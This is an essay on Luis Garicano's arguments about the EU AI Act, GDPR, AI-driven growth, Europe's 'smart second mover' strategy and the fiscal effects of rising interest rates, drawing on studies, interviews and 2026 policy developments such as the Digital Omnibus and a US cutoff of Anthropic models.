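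In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janßen and colleagues examined 4.1 million apps in Google's store. About a third of the available apps disappeared after GDPR, and the number of new ones fell by half. These estimates rely heavily on timing, so other changes to the store in 2018 may account for part of the decline.

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), by Mert Demirer and colleagues, compares European firms with similar American ones, using records from a large cloud-computing provider. Relative to the American firms, European firms cut the data they stored by 26 percent and their data processing by 15 percent, as if GDPR had made data 20 percent more expensive. Garicano cites Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank whose 2024 report urged the EU to become more competitive, and who has used the same figure.

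Ran Zhuo and colleagues, in *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation on Internet Interconnection* (2021), found that GDPR had practically no effect on the agreements under which networks exchange traffic. The studies that do find harm measure the harm to businesses, not what people gained in privacy, and getting firms to store less personal data was one of the law's aims. GDPR also applies to almost every firm that handles personal data, while the AI Act's high-risk rules apply to a list of uses. The findings are a good reason to worry about the AI Act, but we can't infer from them how large its effect will be.

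### Severe risk, and who "we" are

Anson Ho of Epoch AI asked Garicano about the danger that AI systems throughout the economy might gradually push things off course. Ho suggested that the rules for the largest models were less of a problem because they affect only the richest companies. Garicano replied that he had been talking about the rules for particular uses, and that very large systems "do deserve additional scrutiny" because of existential risk. Pieter Garicano, who is more hostile, complains that the threshold for systemic risk covers models that companies have already released safely. He wants the EU to repeal the whole Act and start again.

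Luis Garicano has little patience with talk of extinction. He called the mood after ChatGPT an "existential risk pandemic", and he expects AI to bring change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. He told Mounk that he could not see why AI companies keep threatening people with extinction and the loss of all their jobs, though he understands that they exaggerate what their products can do in order to sell subscriptions. But a company's odd marketing is not evidence about the risk itself, and some of the people who warn of it have nothing to sell. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers.

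Garicano also doubts that anyone can slow AI down, because China would carry on if the United States stopped. This is a good objection to a pause by one country, but a much weaker one to testing models before release, which takes little time by comparison.

He raises the same problem against Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize. In *Power and Progress* (2023), Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that AI doesn't have to replace workers, because companies choose what to develop. They think companies put too much effort into automation and too little into tools that help people do new things. They want governments to subsidize such tools, stop taxing labor more heavily than machines, and tax digital advertising. Their precedent is renewable energy, which became cheap after decades of subsidies, regulation and public pressure.

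Garicano asks who "we" are when Acemoglu says that "we" can direct technology. It could be China, the United States, firms, workers, lawyers or truck drivers, and they all want different things. He adds that Acemoglu, who has written extensively about how institutions settle such conflicts, knows this better than he does. Acemoglu and Johnson's answer is that the direction of technology currently reflects the interests of a powerful few, and that unions and civic groups need enough power to change it. So the disagreement is over whether such a coalition could win, and whether it would choose well if it did.

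Garicano thinks a government that tried to steer AI, as Acemoglu proposes, would choose badly. His evidence is the EU, which in his view has made "a very Acemoglu effort" and may end up without the technology. But the AI Act is a poor test of Acemoglu's proposal. It doesn't subsidize tools that assist workers or tax automation, and a company that replaces its whole staff with AI can comply with it. Its human oversight requirement comes closest to the proposal, because it makes some high-risk AI a little more like the non-autonomous AI that Ide and Talamàs describe. Under that requirement, a person must be able to intervene but doesn't have to do any of the work.

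### The case for the Act

Defenders of the Act focus on the people whom the software is used to assess. The Commission included education because a badly designed system can affect the course of a person's life and repeat old patterns of discrimination. Something like this happened in England in 2020, when it cancelled school-leaving exams and used a statistical formula to set grades. The formula lowered nearly 40 percent of the grades that teachers had proposed, and the government dropped it after protests. A student who loses a university place this way cannot switch to another supplier, so competition gives her little protection.

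Pieter Garicano replies that Europe regulates too early. He asks what would have happened to the dishwasher if governments in the mid-19th century had declared home appliances high-risk. Today a dishwasher must meet EU safety rules, and its manufacturer declares that it complies, much as the maker of an AI tutor would. But those rules came after decades of experience with electricity. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, by Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), also describes the Act's treatment of general-purpose models as a shift from reactive to proactive regulation. They think this may ease the worry that regulators always lag behind technology, but question whether the EU can enforce the rules and keep them up to date.

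The Act also gives companies one set of rules in place of 27 national ones. Both Garicanos answer that enforcement will undo this, because each country has at least one authority to police the market and another to supervise the bodies that certify products. Pieter Garicano counts more than 55 organizations, all of which must have staff with a deep understanding of AI, data protection and fundamental rights. A lawyer friend of Luis Garicano's sees an upside, because some countries might stay friendly to AI by keeping their authorities weak. That would help companies but defeat the purpose of common rules.

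Regulation is only one possible reason why Europe is behind. Garicano notes that American companies produced 40 large foundation models in 2024, while Chinese companies produced 15 and EU companies three. The Act's rules for such models did not apply until August 2025, so only the expectation of them could have contributed to that gap. In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), the legal scholar Anu Bradford instead blames Europe's fragmented market, shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and difficulty in attracting foreign talent. Garicano accepts that fragmentation matters. A start-up that already struggles to raise money and sell across borders is also least able to absorb a new fixed cost.

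### Has the EU corrected itself?

In September 2025 Draghi called on the EU to suspend the next stage of the high-risk rules, due in August 2026, until it understood their drawbacks better. Garicano was pessimistic, writing that the Commission would not admit error, that national governments were too divided to demand fundamental change, and that the system had no mechanism to encourage self-correction.

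The Commission proposed amendments that November in a package known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament approved them on June 16, 2026, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council followed on June 29. The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on July 27, six days before the high-risk rules were due to apply.

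Those rules now apply from December 2, 2027, to sensitive uses such as education and hiring, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in regulated products. An AI tutor already on the market by December 2027 will not have to comply unless its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The Omnibus also lets all small and medium-sized firms use a simpler quality management system, and it moves AI in machinery out of most of the Act and into the existing law on machines.

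So Garicano was too pessimistic about whether the EU would act. In the preamble, lawmakers concede that the compliance burden has been "heavier than expected", but they attribute this to late technical standards and slow national authorities, not to the choice of what counts as high-risk. Education stays on the high-risk list, and lawmakers added new bans on AI that produces child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. In his 2025 post, Garicano had complained that the EU's other simplification packages cut reporting and extended deadlines without reopening the substance of the laws. That is also a fair description of this package, apart from the change for machinery.

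The Omnibus also gives the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for most AI systems built by the same company or corporate group as the underlying model. This spares the large AI companies from dealing with 27 national authorities, but a start-up that builds an AI tutor on another company's model still has to deal with them.

The rules for general-purpose models, the part of the Act that Garicano is more willing to accept, went ahead on schedule. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

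## How much growth AI can bring, and how Europe could share in it

How much Europe loses by regulating AI badly depends on how much growth AI can bring. Garicano compares AI to the Industrial Revolution but expects a smaller acceleration than many people in Silicon Valley do. Scientists can invent as many cancer drugs as they like, he told Mounk, but trials and approvals will still take years. Better technology won't get homes built in London if neighbors and planning rules stop them. Professions will also protect themselves. If AI could handle the whole sale of a house, Garicano told Epoch AI, lawyers would get their bar association to declare selling one without a lawyer illegal.

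### Weak links and Baumol's cost disease

In *Can AI solve Europe's problems?* (2025), Garicano draws on the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring theory. The space shuttle Challenger exploded because one rubber O-ring failed, and Kremer argued that the worst essential part limits the value of many other products too. Garicano combines this with Baumol's cost disease, which William Baumol described in the 1960s. A string quartet needs as many musicians and as much time to play a piece as it did 200 years ago, but the musicians' pay has to keep up with pay in jobs where productivity has risen, so concerts become more expensive.

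Suppose an economy has 100 workers. Half make goods and half provide care, each worker produces one unit, and people want equal amounts of both. AI then makes goods workers ten times as productive. Nine workers are enough to make the goods, the other 91 provide care, and output of each rises from 50 units to 91, an increase of only 82 percent. Another tenfold improvement in making goods would add just 9 percent, because few workers are left to move into care. Making care workers 20 percent more productive instead would add 18 percent.

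Care also becomes ten times as expensive relative to goods, because nobody who could make ten units of goods will provide care for the price of one. Care now accounts for 91 percent of all spending. In reality people would buy somewhat more of whatever became cheap, but only up to a point. Garicano's example is farming, which shrank as a share of the economy as it became more productive, because people could only eat so much.

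Garicano thinks this will hurt Europe more than other regions because Europe depends heavily on tourism, care and public services. He notes that public spending related to aging is likely to rise from 25 percent of GDP to 29 percent by 2070. But the problem is not unique to Europe, since the United States spends a larger share of its GDP on health care than any EU country.

European labor law is a more distinctive obstacle, although some of Garicano's examples are weak. He writes that dismissal costs in Italy and Spain stop many automation projects from breaking even. The Italian charge he cites is at most about €1,900 per worker (41 percent of a €1,550 monthly benefit cap for each of the last three years of service), or double that in a collective layoff. Spanish severance pay is a more serious cost, at 20 days' wages per year of service, up to a full year's pay.

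### Between Acemoglu and explosive growth

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise American total factor productivity by at most 0.66 percent over ten years. Total factor productivity is the output a country gets from given amounts of labor and capital. He multiplied the share of tasks that AI would affect in that time, 4.6 percent, by an average cost saving of 14.4 percent. At the other extreme are Epoch AI's models, where AI does people's work, the extra output pays for more chips, and the chips run more AI. Annual growth in these models passes 20 percent once AI has automated about 30 percent of tasks.

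Garicano thinks Epoch AI's forecast is much too optimistic and Acemoglu's too pessimistic, but he offers no figure of his own. Acemoglu's estimate that AI would affect 4.6 percent of tasks came from studies of much weaker AI than we have now. Still, if AI affected 30 percent of tasks and saved no more on each than Acemoglu assumed, his method would give a productivity gain of only 4.3 percent over a decade. For a large effect, AI also has to save much more per task.

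That could happen if AI crosses the autonomy threshold. Garicano told Epoch AI to expect a sudden jump at that point, because people's time would no longer limit output. He accepted that growth might then be much faster for five or ten years. He also thinks the jump could come in one profession after a long period of little visible change, so slow growth today is weak evidence against it.

Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, goes much further. He assumes that compute can eventually do all economically valuable work. As compute grows, the economy automates all bottleneck work, meaning the tasks essential to growth. People may keep some of the other work, but they earn only the value of the compute needed to replace them. Suppose all human work is equivalent to 100 units of compute and the economy has 900 units. Labor then receives 10 percent of income. When compute reaches 9,900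 units, labor receives 1 percent, and its share keeps falling toward zero. Workers in this example are no poorer than before, but they get none of the growth.

Garicano expects the income to go to people who do the work AI cannot do. He told Mounk that investors can always build more machines, so competition will push the return on machines back to normal. He and Restrepo therefore disagree mainly about whether any essential work will still need people. Garicano's bottlenecks do not settle this, because many of them slow growth without creating many jobs. For example, a trial that measures five-year survival has to follow patients for five years, even if AI runs the whole trial.

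### When GDP falls and people are better off

Some of the gains from AI may never appear in GDP. When Garicano's dishwasher broke, he sent ChatGPT a photograph, learned which part was stuck and removed it. He was better off, but GDP was lower than if he had paid for a repair.

He applies the same reasoning to lawyers. Suppose people spend €10 billion a year on legal services and AI starts providing the same services for free. GDP falls by up to €10 billion until the lawyers find other work and their former clients spend the money elsewhere. Garicano says welfare rises immediately, but at first the clients gain only what the lawyers lose. The net gain comes from people who could never afford a lawyer and now get advice, and later from whatever the lawyers do instead.

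That may take a long time. Garicano's extreme example is a neurosurgeon who has to become a plumber and whose skills and equipment are suddenly worthless. Demand for plumbing may rise before anyone has retrained, which would push up its price. If enough people lose their jobs or fear losing them, they may also spend less and deepen the slump.

### The smart second mover

Garicano wants Europe to concentrate on using AI. In July 2025 he and Jesús Saa-Requejo, chairman of Fondation L'Ontano, set out a strategy for this in *The smart second mover*, published in Silicon Continent. They think Europe would probably fail to catch up with frontier models, the most capable ones available. Its energy costs two to three times as much as America's, planning rules make building very hard, and it has no comparable technology industry. Several companies also sell similar models at falling prices, so catching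 up might not be profitable even if Europe managed it. They compare Europe to 19th-century Germany and America, which did well by applying technology that Britain had invented.

Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect that if AI models become a commodity, the profits will go to the implementation layer, the firms that turn general models into products and working processes for particular sectors. To help these firms, they would loosen the AI Act and GDPR, give tax breaks for adopting AI, and pool anonymized data from factories and hospitals.

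Garicano and Saa-Requejo do want strict rules on interoperability. If a hospital builds its software around one company's model and cannot take its data elsewhere, that company can raise its prices. They would make model suppliers offer standard interfaces, let customers take their data with them, and ban exclusive deals, so that switching models would be as easy as changing a light bulb. They cite as a precedent an EU directive that made banks open their systems to other payment firms. As a warning, they point to the hotel industry, which pays booking platforms up to 30 percent of the price of a room.

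The same reasoning applies to the implementation layer. Garicano and Saa-Requejo advise European firms to integrate AI so deeply that customers find it hard to leave. But in Silicon Continent's *The Smart Second Mover, Part II* (2026), they say a hospital must be able to replace an AI tool without losing data or retraining staff. If it can, the tool's maker cannot charge much more than its competitors, and most of the gain goes to the hospital and its patients. That would be good for Europe, but whether the tool's maker is European would then matter less.

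### Creating the missing firms

By 2026 Garicano and Saa-Requejo had decided that deregulation and open standards were not enough, because Europe has so few implementation firms. They now want governments to create demand by buying AI tools for defense, health, education, and tax and social security offices. The EU would set common technical standards, while individual hospitals, schools and army units would choose what to buy. Large digital companies would pay a new tax and could settle part of it by investing in joint ventures with European partners.

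Their model for public purchasing is Ukraine, which had seven drone manufacturers before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 and more than 500 by 2025. The government committed over $2.5 billion to domestic producers in 2024 and 2025, gave small grants to teams with new designs, and let military units choose their own drones. Garicano and Saa-Requejo admit that the war helped a great deal, because soldiers have every reason to reject bad drones and quickly find out which ones work. A school may need years to learn whether an AI tutor helps, and a bad choice there doesn't put lives at risk.

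The case for joint ventures comes from the Chinese car industry. From 1994 foreign carmakers had to work with a Chinese partner and could own at most half of the venture. Many state-owned partners collected the profits and never learned to design good cars. But workers took what they had learned to other Chinese firms, and suppliers that had met foreign standards sold the same parts to independent carmakers. In 2001 Chinese models had 65 percent more faults than cars from the joint ventures, and by 2014 only 33 percent more. The eventual winners in electric cars, such as BYD, were independent firms that used these suppliers.

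Garicano and Saa-Requejo conclude that European engineers would likewise learn by building AI products with American companies. This may well be right, but China needed decades and used very high tariffs to keep out imported cars. American AI companies can already sell to Europe without a partner, and under this proposal they could also pay the whole tax in cash.

### Who captures the value

The strategy depends on models becoming interchangeable. In May 2026, Garicano and Saa-Requejo defended this assumption in *Three theses on AI value capture* by comparing prices. A million output tokens (the small chunks of text that models produce) cost $1.15 from the Chinese model MiniMax M2.5 and $25 from Claude Opus 4.6. Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue that cheap models limit what the leading companies can charge. But customers would not pay about 22 times as much for Claude if they thought the two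 models were interchangeable.

Anthropic, the maker of Claude, also told investors to expect its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, on revenue of $10.9 billion, up from $4.8 billion in the first quarter. Garicano and Saa-Requejo reply that AI companies must spend their profits on the next model or fall behind, as happened to EMI, the British firm that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s and needed a rescue by 1980. They expect chipmakers to keep more of the money, because the Taiwanese company TSMC's factories cannot keep up with demand. That would help Europe a little, since the Dutch company ASML makes equipment that those factories need.

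They also think that better models add little in most organizations. A tax authority, for instance, can already use AI to flag suspicious returns, but it must justify every adverse decision in law and defend it on appeal. Their view fits Garicano's argument about messy jobs. It is less convincing where firms compete directly, because a firm with a slightly better model may win.

In a footnote to their second essay, Garicano and Saa-Requejo concede that "all of this changes" if a single firm achieves artificial general intelligence and AI becomes a concentrated industry.

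### When America cut off access

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials cited national security, and the company believed they were worried about a way around Fable's safeguards. To comply, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Fable came back at the end of June, after Anthropic promised to let the government test future models before release.

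This is the best argument against relying on foreign models. *Krugman, Fable 5, and Europe in Decline?* compares a European alternative to flood insurance, whose value can't be judged from an average year. Air Street Press' *Europe cannot rent its way to AI sovereignty* accepts that Europe cannot match American spending, but argues that a credible model of its own would give it leverage. The think tank CFG wants a "CERN for AI" with enough compute to train sovereign models. According to DW, the economist Philippe Aghion, whose work on bottlenecks Garicano uses, would prefer a Franco-German version of DARPA, the American defense research agency.

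Garicano and Saa-Requejo had already moved in this direction a month before the cutoff, proposing that Europe and other middle powers jointly fund an open-weight model slightly behind the frontier, which anyone could download and run. The model would keep prices down and serve as a backup if the United States rationed access. In June a backup would have made little difference, because Anthropic's older models stayed available and the best open models were only about four months behind the frontier. In a wider conflict, Europe could also lose access to American chips and cloud services, and might then struggle to run any model.

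Two days after the order, Pieter Garicano and Simon Grimm (2026), in *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe*, argued against building a European rival. They point out that Meta will spend $125 billion on chips this year, more than Germany spends on defense, and still cannot catch up. Europe has depended on Google's software for twenty years without much harm, and American companies will lobby against cutoffs if Europeans are important customers.

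But Garicano and Grimm doubt that intelligence is becoming a commodity. After using Fable, they found its predecessor painful to work with. They argue that in law, trading and business a tiny advantage can bring an enormous reward, so "the second mover earns nothing". They mean companies that build models, so Europe could still adopt other companies' models. But their argument suggests that the shared model Luis Garicano wants would need permanent subsidies, and that European firms would suffer if they had to rely on it.

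*Europe's artificial intelligence strategy should be built on European strengths* (2026), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, agrees that Europe has more to gain from adopting AI than from developing it, because rivals soon copy any lead. But Bruegel wants the EU to enforce its digital rules more strictly and opposes public purchasing that favors European companies. Garicano and Saa-Requejo would let any firm compete for public contracts, but the joint ventures they propose would have to hire and train engineers in Europe.

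### How far adoption has come

In 2025, 20 percent of EU businesses used AI, up from 7.7 percent in 2021, according to data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*. The share was above 60 percent in information and communication but generally below 12 percent in construction, transport and hospitality. The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* reports national shares from 5.2 percent in Romania to 42 percent in Denmark. The AI Act and GDPR apply in both countries, so EU law cannot explain the difference. Finland and Sweden had the next-highest shares, although Garicano names Nordic collective bargaining as an obstacle to AI.

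EUbusiness reported in *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026) that half of the smaller companies in an EU survey named high investment costs as an obstacle, 49 percent legal uncertainty and 48 percent a lack of expertise. Many companies therefore share Garicano's complaint about regulation, but simpler rules would not solve the other two problems, which are about as common. The 42 percent in the headline includes the use of software for managing staff, and most of these companies use AI only in a limited, experimental way.

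In *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, Colajanni (2026) found that AI use was associated with higher labor productivity, although this may be because productive firms are quicker to adopt AI. Small firms lagged in every country she studied.

### R without G

Garicano fears that if Europe adopts AI too slowly, it will face higher interest rates because of growth in other countries, without sharing in that growth. In Silicon Continent's *r without g*, r is the interest rate on public debt and g is the growth rate of the economy. An AI boom would raise r because companies would need money for data centers, while young people who expected to be richer would save less. Investors can move their money between countries, so European governments would also have to pay more to borrow, even if the boom happened in America.

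Suppose a country's GDP and public debt are both €100 billion, and its interest and growth rates are both 2 percent. Debt and GDP then grow at the same pace, so debt stays at 100 percent of GDP as long as taxes cover all spending except interest. If the interest rate rises to 4 percent while growth stays at 2 percent, a year later the debt is €104 billion and GDP is €102 billion. To keep the ratio at 100 percent, the government needs a primary surplus, which is revenue minus all spending except interest, of €2 billion, or about 2 percent of GDP. It needs a similar surplus every year that this gap between interest and growth lasts. Without these surpluses, the debt reaches about 121 percent of GDP after ten years.

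The required surplus is roughly the interest rate minus the growth rate, multiplied by the ratio of debt to GDP. Garicano cites Adrien Auclert and colleagues, who calculated that slower productivity growth since the 1950s had lowered interest rates by 1.18 percentage points. If AI reversed that fall in rates and Europe did not grow faster, France, with debt at 113 percent of GDP, would eventually need another 1.3 percent of GDP a year, and Italy, at 135 percent, would need 1.6 percent. The cost would build up gradually, because governments pay the new rate only when they refinance old debt. Free legal advice would not help them pay, because they cannot tax a service that nobody buys.

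Andrei Potlogea, who interviewed Garicano for Epoch AI, objected that Europe lends more to the rest of the world than it borrows, so higher rates should make Europeans richer. Garicano agreed, but said that in countries like France and Spain only the richest few percent own many financial assets, while most people depend on state pensions. Governments could tax the winners, though some of those people might move abroad. Potlogea also suggested that people who fear for their jobs might save more, which would lower rates. Garicano agreed this was possible but expects rates to rise, as most economists do. His scenario depends on AI causing a boom that is large enough to raise world interest rates but mostly happens outside Europe. If Acemoglu's estimate is right, rates will barely change.
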